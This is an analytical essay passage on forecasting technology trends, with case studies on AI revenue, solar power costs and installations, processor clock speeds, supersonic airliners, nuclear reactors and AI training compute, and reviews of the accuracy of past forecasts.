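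This position does not depend on underestimating test scores, so the errors on FrontierMath or METR's tasks do not count against it. Revenue growth is a better objection. By August 2026 companies and individuals were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month, and each paying company had to approve a budget and decide how to use the software. If organisations change slowly, it is hard to explain how their spending grew 3.5-fold in about seven months. You and Bye also link the surge to a jump in what coding agents could do, which would mean that capability determined how fast spending grew.

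Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could give two good replies. The first is that much of the revenue surge came from writing software, whose results are unusually easy to check. The second is that a company can buy access to a model in an afternoon but needs far longer to reorganise its work around it. You and Bye give the second reply some support when they write that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more people took it up. This implies that organisations are already well behind what the models can do. Revenue growth shows that spending can follow capability quickly in some kinds of work, but it is much weaker evidence about wages, hiring or output.

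Separating quantities that were already compounding from events that needed someone's permission or a change in professional habits therefore works better than separating forecasts about capability from forecasts about the economy. Forecasters were too low on revenue and hours of AI-assisted work, which were already growing, and too high on public concern, shopping agents and the end of radiology, which had no growth record to extend. Institutions do not always prevent compounding, as Waymo's rides show, but they can delay its start and then slow it, so a forecaster needs evidence on both the delay and the growth rate.

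GDP fits neither side of this division because it is a large, slow-growing total with a small, fast-growing component. OpenAI's and Anthropic's $105 billion is about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, the increase would equal about 0.2% of world output in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 1.6% in the third and almost 5% in the fourth. The effect on GDP would be smaller where spending on AI replaced other spending, and larger where AI was worth more to its users than they paid. For the first year or two, the growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations, and the no-change forecast would look very accurate.

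If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, a naive extrapolation that You and Bye do not regard as a reasonable forecast. Revenue growth therefore has to slow sharply, or the economy has to change a great deal. Four more triplings by August 2030 would bring the two companies' revenue to about $8.5 trillion a year. The median respondent's forecast of 2.5% growth in US output also resolves in 2030.

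## Solar power and the falling cost of technologies

Solar power has decades of growth data, while AI companies' revenue has only a few years, too little to show how long such growth usually lasts. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, calculate that the world's energy from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. The best-known energy forecasts missed most of this growth, while forecasts that extended the trend in solar costs did much better. Solar is therefore the strongest case outside AI for trusting trends, though the newest installation figures complicate it.

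### Two decades of nearly flat forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report that is a standard reference for policymakers. In 2000, according to a press article that Energy Bulletin republished, the agency expected the world to have a total of 18 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of solar capacity by 2020. The world installed about 135 GW in 2020 alone.

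Later Outlooks kept repeating the mistake. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph that the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra has drawn for years, comparing the agency's projections with actual installations. In the Outlook's central scenario, yearly installations stayed at about their current level. Each year the agency raised the starting point to match what the world had just built, then drew another nearly flat line, like a forecaster who accepts every new reading but assumes no growth. When yearly installations are flat, total capacity still rises, but only by the same amount each year.

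Shorter-range forecasts were also too low until recently.

| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Forecast, GW | Built, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | 2024 | at most 125 | 595 |
| IEA, 2020 | 2020 | just over 90 | about 135 |
| IEA, 2021 | 2022 | 162 | about 244 |
| IEA, October 2025 | 2025 | nearly 600 | 605 |

The IEA's forecasts from 2020 and 2021 appear in PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. In 2020 the agency expected solar installations to fall from the previous year's 109 GW, but they rose despite the pandemic. That July, pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reported that the agency had begun to take solar seriously, but its forecast for 2022 was still a third too low.

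Commercial forecasters also tended to underestimate solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. BloombergNEF, another research firm, has acknowledged that its solar forecasts were almost always close to the actual figures or well below them.

The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from the industry association SolarPower Europe, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The association's count for 2025 is 10% above the IEA's, a difference too small to explain misses of a third or more. Some organisations count the direct current that panels can produce, while others count the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. De l'Epine (2026), who works on the IEA's solar research programme,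 says this continues to confuse the statistics.

### Scenarios, growth limits and cost floors

The agency defends the Outlook by saying that it contains scenarios, not predictions. Its central scenario in those years estimated how much solar the world would build under the policies that governments had adopted or announced. Subsidy schemes have budgets and end dates, so a model that assumes no further schemes will show installations levelling off. If governments then renew the schemes, as they often did, the scenario's assumptions no longer hold, so it has not strictly failed. Way and colleagues note that modellers usually call such results "projections" to signal that they should not be read as forecasts.

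This defence covers only part of the record. The IEA figures in the table come from the agency's market reports, which do forecast the next few years. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) found that even the Outlook's most ambitious scenarios were far too low, which policy assumptions cannot explain. After governments had strengthened support for solar several times, the agency could also have used that history as a base rate for whether they would do so again.

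Cost projections were also wrong. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which climate researchers use to compare policies. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% yearly fall cuts the cost by 23%, while a 15% yearly fall cuts it by 80%.

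Many of these models include falling costs, but modellers cap how fast a technology can spread and set a floor below which its cost cannot fall. Without such limits, a model that looks for the cheapest energy system, and in which building more solar makes solar cheaper, tends to choose implausibly large amounts of it very early. Way and colleagues found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and they know of no evidence for having them. Both kinds of limit push the results towards less solar at a higher price. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* lists outdated data as another likely cause of low solar projections.

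Fear of ridicule may also lead experts to underestimate how fast costs will fall. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that much in a decade. He also thinks that scarce materials might limit how far costs can fall, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material for panels, became expensive.

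### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

Recent installation figures fit the flat line much better. By SolarPower Europe's count, yearly installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The association expects them to fall 8% to 612 GW in 2026, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*, mostly because it forecasts a 24% drop in China after policy changes there. China installed more than half of the world's total in 2025. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) gives a similar forecast from the research firm GlobalData, which expects a recovery from 2027.

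If the 612 GW figure for 2026 is right, a forecaster who predicted no change when 2024 ended will be within 3%, while one who extended the 44% growth rate will have forecast about 1,230 GW, twice the actual amount.

The IEA is again forecasting nearly flat annual solar installations. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3.6 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW) of new solar over the six years from 2026 to 2031. That is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 level. The agency's record is a reason to expect more, but this time the slowdown has already begun, and de l'Epine describes an obstacle that hardly existed when solar was small. In some countries, grid operators increasingly have to switch panels off when they produce more power than the grid can use, which cuts the owners' profits until more storage and stronger grids are in place.

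An earlier extrapolation also shows how a trend in installations can mislead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, extended 30 years of growth at 42.5% a year and found that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. By 2025 solar supplied more than 8% of electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity generation uses about 40% of the world's energy, so solar supplied roughly 3% of all energy, about a third of the 10% or so that the trend implied for that year. The IEA scenario looks too low, since solar is already halfway to the 2050 share after more than doubling its output in three years.

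Farmer and Lafond offered the extrapolation only to answer claims that solar could not grow fast enough to matter. They gave it no margin of error and warned that output seems more likely than cost to stray from an exponential trend. Their main work, and most of the evidence that technological trends are reliable, concerns cost.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers now apply "Moore's law" to many technologies besides transistors, to mean that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the cost today is *p* and it falls by a fraction *r* each year, the cost after *t* years is *p*(1 − *r*)^*t*.

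Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made, called cumulative output, doubles. If *x* is cumulative output, the cost is *Bx*^(−*w*), where *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.32 gives a fall of 20%.

Suppose a solar panel costs $100, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative output doubles every two years. After eight years and four doublings, Wright's law gives a cost of $100 × 0.8⁴, or $41. Moore's law, with costs falling 10.6% a year, gives the same result. If cumulative output instead doubles every four years, Wright's law gives two doublings and a cost of $64 after eight years, while Moore's law still gives $41. These round numbers are close to solar's history,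 in which costs fell by about 10% a year.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while output grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, but they have different implications for policy. Under Moore's law, costs fall with time whatever anyone does, whereas Wright's law associates buying more panels with faster progress. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law for this reason, though they caution that output is a proxy for effort such as research and investment and does not itself cause costs to fall.

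If the IEA's newest forecast is right, solar may soon help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. De l'Epine puts total capacity at 2.9 TW at the end of 2025. Another 3.6 TW would bring it to 6.5 TW, or about 1.2 doublings in six years. With the round numbers from the example, Wright's law implies that costs would fall 23% over those six years, and Moore's law implies 49%.

### Tests on past data

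Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four other rules on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what came next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast too high or too low, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

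Farmer and Lafond then worked out how large the errors should be. Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the last *m* years and assumes that it will continue from the latest cost. Real costs also receive a random shock each year, with a standard deviation of *K*. Their basic formula for the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost, *t* years ahead, is approximately

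*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new, permanent shock, so this part of the squared error grows in proportion to time. The second term comes from misjudging the growth rate. The forecaster estimates that rate by averaging *m* noisy changes, which gives the estimate a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same error is repeated every year, so after *t* years it is *t* times as large and its square is *t*² times as large.

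The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*, which means someone is forecasting as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, not knowing the true rate is the bigger source of error.

Solar panels had a *K* of 0.15. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be wrong, so a factor of 2 means the actual cost would be half or double the forecast.

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 33 past changes |
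|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, apparently because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Once they allowed for this, the formula fitted well at nearly every horizon. Forecasts also kept improving with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest Farmer and Lafond could test properly. If the rates of progress had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse.

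They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved somewhat more slowly than their trends implied, though there were fewer data. A forecaster who extended the trends would therefore have been about right on average for a decade and slightly too optimistic after that.

The method also gives a full range of outcomes for one technology. The price of solar panels fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

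Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that halves in cost every year would have a *K* of about 0.55. Even if its rate of improvement were known exactly, a two-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.5 after allowing for the runs of good and bad years. But its cost would be expected to fall fourfold over those two years, so there is only about a 7% chance that it would not fall at all. A no-change forecast would be a poor central estimate for such a technology, and a trend line without a wide range around it would be overconfident.

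### Experts against the cost models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the most direct comparison between these models and human judgment. They used surveys in which specialists gave probability ranges for the future costs of energy technologies. For six technologies, they compared the specialists' forecasts for 2019 with those from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against the actual costs.

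The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, reports that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The specialists tended to give narrower ranges, much like the Hypermind forecasters whose 90% ranges missed the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU.

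More surprisingly, the medians from both methods were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, so even the trend models expected too little progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market changes had sped up the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closely related, as AI test scores are. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, because the study covered few technologies and the forecasts extended at most ten years ahead. The study also does not test tournament habits directly, because its experts were not superforecasters.

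Specialists may do better on questions that suit what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts judge how complex a technology is and how much each unit must be adapted to its site. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies fell. For solar panels, wind turbines and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

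Way and colleagues extended the model-based approach by adding an error range like Farmer and Lafond's to Wright's law. In hindcasts for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. Forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from electricity, because the record was short and erratic. The XPT's forecasters also had trouble with hydrogen. Way and colleagues add that a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs using a simple version of Wright's law was far more accurate than any IEA or climate-model projection at the time.

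They then estimated what it would cost to replace fossil fuels by about 2050. Compared with keeping the present energy system, the expected saving was about $12 trillion if future costs are discounted by 1.4% a year and $5 trillion if they are discounted by 5%. The chance of some saving was about 80%. These figures depend on how much the world builds, which Wright's law does not forecast. The scenario assumed that solar would grow for about another decade at somewhat below its long-run rate of 44% a year. Solar output grew by about 27% in 2025, and if annual installations stay flat, the growth rate will fall every year.

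### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Steady falls in cost are unusual. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond report that the prices of more than a hundred minerals have also stayed flat, because deposits have become harder to mine as mining methods have improved. Capturing carbon dioxide for use in oil fields has become no cheaper in 50 years. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose, and for several decades forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. Those forecasters expected progress that did not come, which is the opposite of the solar modellers' mistake.

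The technologies in the hindcasts had already passed several filters. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and output. A product that failed in its first few years would rarely leave such a record. They note that yearly output seldom fell much for any technology in their database, which would be odd in a representative sample of inventions.

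Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, sugar and Brazilian ethanol. They tested each complete series, so the selection used data that a forecaster partway through it would not have had. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose again was likely to be removed. The finding that trends were unbiased for a decade is therefore partly a result of the selection. The sample is also narrow, because the database classes 39 of the remaining 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as computer hardware or electronics.

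The selection affects the error formula less. For a technology with no real trend, the method would usually estimate a rate near zero, and the formula already allows for the chance that a short run of good years distorts the estimate. Its error margins should hold up reasonably well for such technologies, though an average new technology may not follow solar's path.

Nuclear power and solar panels were both new in the late 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite launched in 1958 carried the first practical solar cells. Forecasters then had no cost records to show which would get cheaper. Cost models became useful for solar only after it had a cost record of its own. For a technology without one, forecasters have to estimate the rate of progress from a reference class.

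## Growth trends that were extrapolated too far

A long record of growth does not guarantee more growth. By 2000, the clock speed of processors, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, had been rising for about 30 years, nearly as long as the longest cost series that Nagy and colleagues tested. By 2005 the growth had almost stopped. Forecasters also expected too much growth in supersonic travel, nuclear power and the computing used to train AI. Reviews of hundreds of old predictions give some idea of how common such errors were.

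### The 10-gigahertz processor

Intel began selling its Pentium 4 processor in late 2000, at about 1.5 gigahertz (GHz, or billion steps a second). AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* forecast that the design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within about five years, partly because Intel's previous design had sped up almost ninefold over its life. This was reference-class forecasting from a single past case. In August 2001, a day after Intel launched a 2 GHz version, executive vice president Paul Otellini demonstrated a 3.5 GHz prototype. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reports him saying that Intel also expected the design to reach 10 GHz in its lifetime.

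The chip industry also published a joint plan that looked about 15 years ahead. In the 1999 edition, projected clock speeds rose by about 19% a year (Design & Reuse, 2001). In the 2001 edition, they reached almost 29 GHz (Kahng, 2002).

| Forecast | Year | Forecast speed | Intel's fastest chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 industry plan | 2004 | 3.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| AnandTech, around 2000 | 2005 | 8 to 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
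| 2001 industry plan | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | under 4 GHz |
| 2001 industry plan | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | just over 4 GHz |

The 1999 plan was almost exactly right about 2004, but it also projected that clock speeds would keep rising, to 4.15 GHz in 2005. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (October 2004) reported that Intel had abandoned its 4 GHz chip and would instead put two slower processors on one chip. Two decades later, Intel's fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz, but only in short bursts.

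The cause was heat. For decades designers had relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors also need less voltage. A chip's power use is proportional to *N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *N* is the number of transistors, *C* the electrical capacitance of each one, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. With each new generation, *N* doubled, *C* fell by about 30% and *f* rose by about 40%. As long as *V* also fell by 30%, power use changed by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.96, so chips got faster without getting hotter.

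By 2003 engineers no longer expected voltage to fall that quickly, because very low-voltage transistors leak current even when they are off. An article in ACM Queue (2003) assumed a fall of 15% per generation, which it considered aggressive, and concluded that power use would become prohibitive. With that figure, the same formula gives a 42% rise in power per generation. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 already used about 75 watts, so a chip four generations later would have needed about 300 watts. According to Keast (2006), cutting the voltage from 5 volts to 1 had by itself reduced power 25-fold, but the industry expected only one more halving over the next 15 years.

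Some people at Intel expected this. At a conference in 2001, the year of Otellini's demonstration, Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, warned that "fundamental power limitations" would constrain the old approach. Dan Luu, whose review of futurists Sempere quoted, recalls that engineers widely expected Dennard scaling to end, and that Luu's contemporaries discussed it in undergraduate classes. The industry plan changed more slowly. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) discussed a "power gap", but a commenter who compared successive editions, in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, found that the 2007 edition was the first to list power among the reasons clock speeds would grow more slowly.

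### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. The usual formula for one is the logistic curve, on which the growth rate falls as the quantity rises. The growth rate at any moment is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is the quantity, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate. The growth rate is only 1% below its initial value when the quantity is at 1% of the ceiling, and 50% below it at half the ceiling.

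The table compares exponential growth with two logistic curves that have different ceilings. All three start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years the three curves are within 3% of one another. If each measurement could be off by 10%, a forecaster with five years of data could not tell which curve was right, and the ceiling of a fitted logistic curve would depend largely on the noise. By year 15 the exponential forecast is 34 times as high as the lowest curve and more than four times as high as the middle one.

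The ceiling becomes visible in the data only when growth is close to it. In year 8, the lowest curve is a fifth below the exponential, but it is already at a fifth of its ceiling, with only 2.3 doublings left. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of flattening will get little warning, especially if the quantity doubles quickly.

Real growth can also stop more abruptly than a logistic curve does. The clock speed of Intel's fastest Pentium 4 rose from 2 GHz in August 2001 to 3.2 GHz in 2003, but then rose only about 12% in the following year. The slowdown was visible about a year before Intel gave up on reaching 4 GHz.

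Knowing that all growth eventually flattens does not help much in predicting when it will. Some LEAP panelists gave low forecasts for FrontierMath scores because they thought the S-curve was about to flatten, and scores soon passed those forecasts. Predicting an S-curve is useful only with some independent evidence about the level at which it will flatten.

### Supersonic airliners

The Douglas DC-3, the leading airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 570. Speeds had doubled roughly every 15 years, and a forecaster who extended that trend in 1958 would have expected about 1,300 miles an hour by 1976, the year Concorde began carrying passengers at about 1,350.

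For another 18 years, engineers could therefore build aircraft as fast as the trend predicted, but airlines did not buy them in the numbers expected. In the 1960s the US government's supersonic airliner programme was based on an expected market of about 500 aircraft by 1990, and Concorde's British and French makers hoped to sell 350. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft in 1971, and only 14 Concordes ever flew for airlines. When the last one retired in 2003, the trend implied speeds above 4,500 miles an hour, but ordinary airliners still cruised at about the speed of the 707.

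Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets. Its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which limited Concorde mainly to ocean routes. Engineers knew about both problems in the 1960s. Sales forecasts depended on how much passengers would pay to save a few hours, and most preferred cheaper seats on larger, slower aircraft.

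Progress in transport as a whole slowed in those years. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in transport, new materials, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the only large field where that person would have expected too little.

### A thousand reactors

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have about 1,000 large reactors by 2000. The country had 104 that year, with a total capacity of about 98 GW, so the forecast was about ten times the actual number.

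Slower growth in demand explains about half of the overshoot if each cause is measured in doublings. American electricity use had grown about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and use only doubled. If nuclear power had kept its planned share of this smaller total, the country would have had about 330 large reactors. The rest came from utilities' choices. They cancelled more than 100 planned reactors as construction costs and interest rates rose, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added delays and opposition.

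Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a similar European forecast from 1967, which predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The figures must refer to nuclear plants, since the Community's total capacity was already far above 3,700 megawatts. Its six original members had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000.

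That forecast was four times too high, but a no-change forecast would have been 24 times too low because France built so many reactors. In the United States, a forecast of no change from the 23 GW of 1973 would have been about four times too low, which was closer than the commission's tenfold error. Whether extending a trend that later breaks is worse than ignoring it therefore depends on how much growth happens before the break.

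### The computing used to train AI

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI did not predict how long this would last and said past trends could not settle the question, but many people cited the figure as the pace of AI.

The pace did not last. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, had the largest training run in OpenAI's analysis, at about 1,900 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day.) OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published about 32 months later, used about 3,600. That was about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied almost 700 times as much. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months.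 Over five years, growth at OpenAI's rate would lead to about 100 times as much compute as growth at Epoch AI's.

This may be one reason why the Metaculus forecasters in Open Philanthropy's tournament, who began in 2019, expected too much growth in computing power.

A budget calculation could have shown in 2018 that the trend would slow. The price of a given amount of computing was halving roughly every two years, so elevenfold growth in computing each year required about eightfold growth in spending. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have risen from $1 million to more than $30 billion in five years. Fast growth had been possible from 2012 because researchers started with one or two graphics cards and could add others at little cost.

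However, the calculation does not give an exact date, because it depends on how much companies are willing to spend. After ChatGPT, investors paid for training runs that would have seemed absurd in 2018, and growth continued for years at the slower but still very fast rate.

### What can reveal a ceiling

In all four cases, there was evidence of a limit outside the growth curve. For clock speed, it was a chip's power use and the expected fall in voltage, both of which engineers published. For training compute, it was the cost of the next few doublings compared with the largest plausible budget. Airliners and reactors faced limits on demand, which are harder to estimate because demand must itself be forecast. The Atomic Energy Commission could rely on a long, steady record of electricity growth, but that trend broke at the same time.

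Claims about limits have a mixed record too. Climate modellers set floors for the cost of solar power, and the actual cost fell below them. Chip designers several times passed limits they had thought firm. A limit deserves more weight when it can be calculated from existing measurements, as with heat in chips, than when it rests on a general feeling that progress cannot go on.

The choice of measure also matters. Clock speed stalled, but manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. A forecaster who extrapolated transistors per chip would have done well for many more years, while one who extrapolated clock speed would have been wrong almost at once.

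### The 1967 list for the year 2000

Single cases can mislead because people tend to remember the most spectacular failures. Several researchers have instead checked whole collections of forecasts. One of the best-known collections is a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called "very likely" to appear before 2000.

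Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for one that made no sense in hindsight. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

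Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, in which falling costs attracted more users and inventors and so kept progress going. This agrees with Kay's view that electronics was the exception.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that. Giving each of the 100 a 90% chance would produce an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.90, the same as being certain that none would happen. Giving each a 45% chance would score 0.50, about the same as a coin toss. On this list, assuming change and assuming no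 change were equally bad, though they failed in different fields.

Muehlhauser warns that nobody recorded what other informed people expected in 1967, so it is hard to say how difficult the forecasts were. Many of the forecasts were also vague enough for the judges to disagree.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil has extended exponential trends further than almost anyone, expecting progress in technology as a whole to keep accelerating. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had nine volunteers rate 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group's figures in the same categories were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct. When 34 volunteers later rated 105 of his statements about 2019, they judged about half to be simply false.

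Luu checked a different list, which Kurzweil's admirers had used to claim 86% accuracy, and found 7%. The gap between 7% and 42% probably has more to do with which predictions were chosen and how strictly they were judged than with anything Kurzweil did. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score. But every outside review puts his accuracy well below his own estimate.

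Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy started from an inflated rate and assumed an acceleration that the data did not show. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan each year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people already alive could expect to live indefinitely. Luu points out that the actual gain was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth since 1950 had been roughly linear or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year every year to 2029.

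He did much better on some subjects. A commenter on Armstrong's review recalls that in the 1980s he predicted a computer would beat the human chess champion in 1998, and it happened in 1997. Another commenter found that his errors were concentrated in hardware and biology, while several of his software predictions for 2019, such as speech recognition and machine translation in everyday conversation, came true in the few years before then. Luu thinks Kurzweil's main mistake was looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what produced it. He predicted unending acceleration in chip-making when engineers expected the gains in speed to end.

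### Trend methods against expert opinion

The largest reviews come from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, formerly the Tauri Group, which first studied technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only two of nine characteristics were significantly related to accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Expert forecasts most often came true eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the timing better. Forecasts about computers and robots were again the most accurate. *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes an extension of the study to 1,055 forecasts, in which numerical trends also did best.

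Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as right if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003.

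| Method | Forecasts checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Quantitative trends had a threefold advantage over expert opinion. That is very unlikely to be chance if the forecasts are comparable, but they are not very comparable. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and many were about inventions that did not yet exist. Half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The 28 from a NASA report on space did best, at 68%, while the ten from a report on agriculture did much worse, at 20%. The threefold advantage may reflect the subjects as much as the methods.

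The claim that every method beat an uninformed guess is even weaker. Mullins estimated that random guesses would be right 21% of the time, more often than the experts. The statistical test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, so failing to find evidence against that assumption does not show that a method is better. Open Philanthropy itself advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because the study treats every forecast as a claim about when an event would first occur, which misrepresents many of them.

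Despite those cautions, the reviews consistently indicate that forecasters who extended measured trends did better than those who relied on opinion, although the trend methods were wrong about half the time even with a generous margin of error. Meng and colleagues likewise found that models predicted energy costs better than specialists did.

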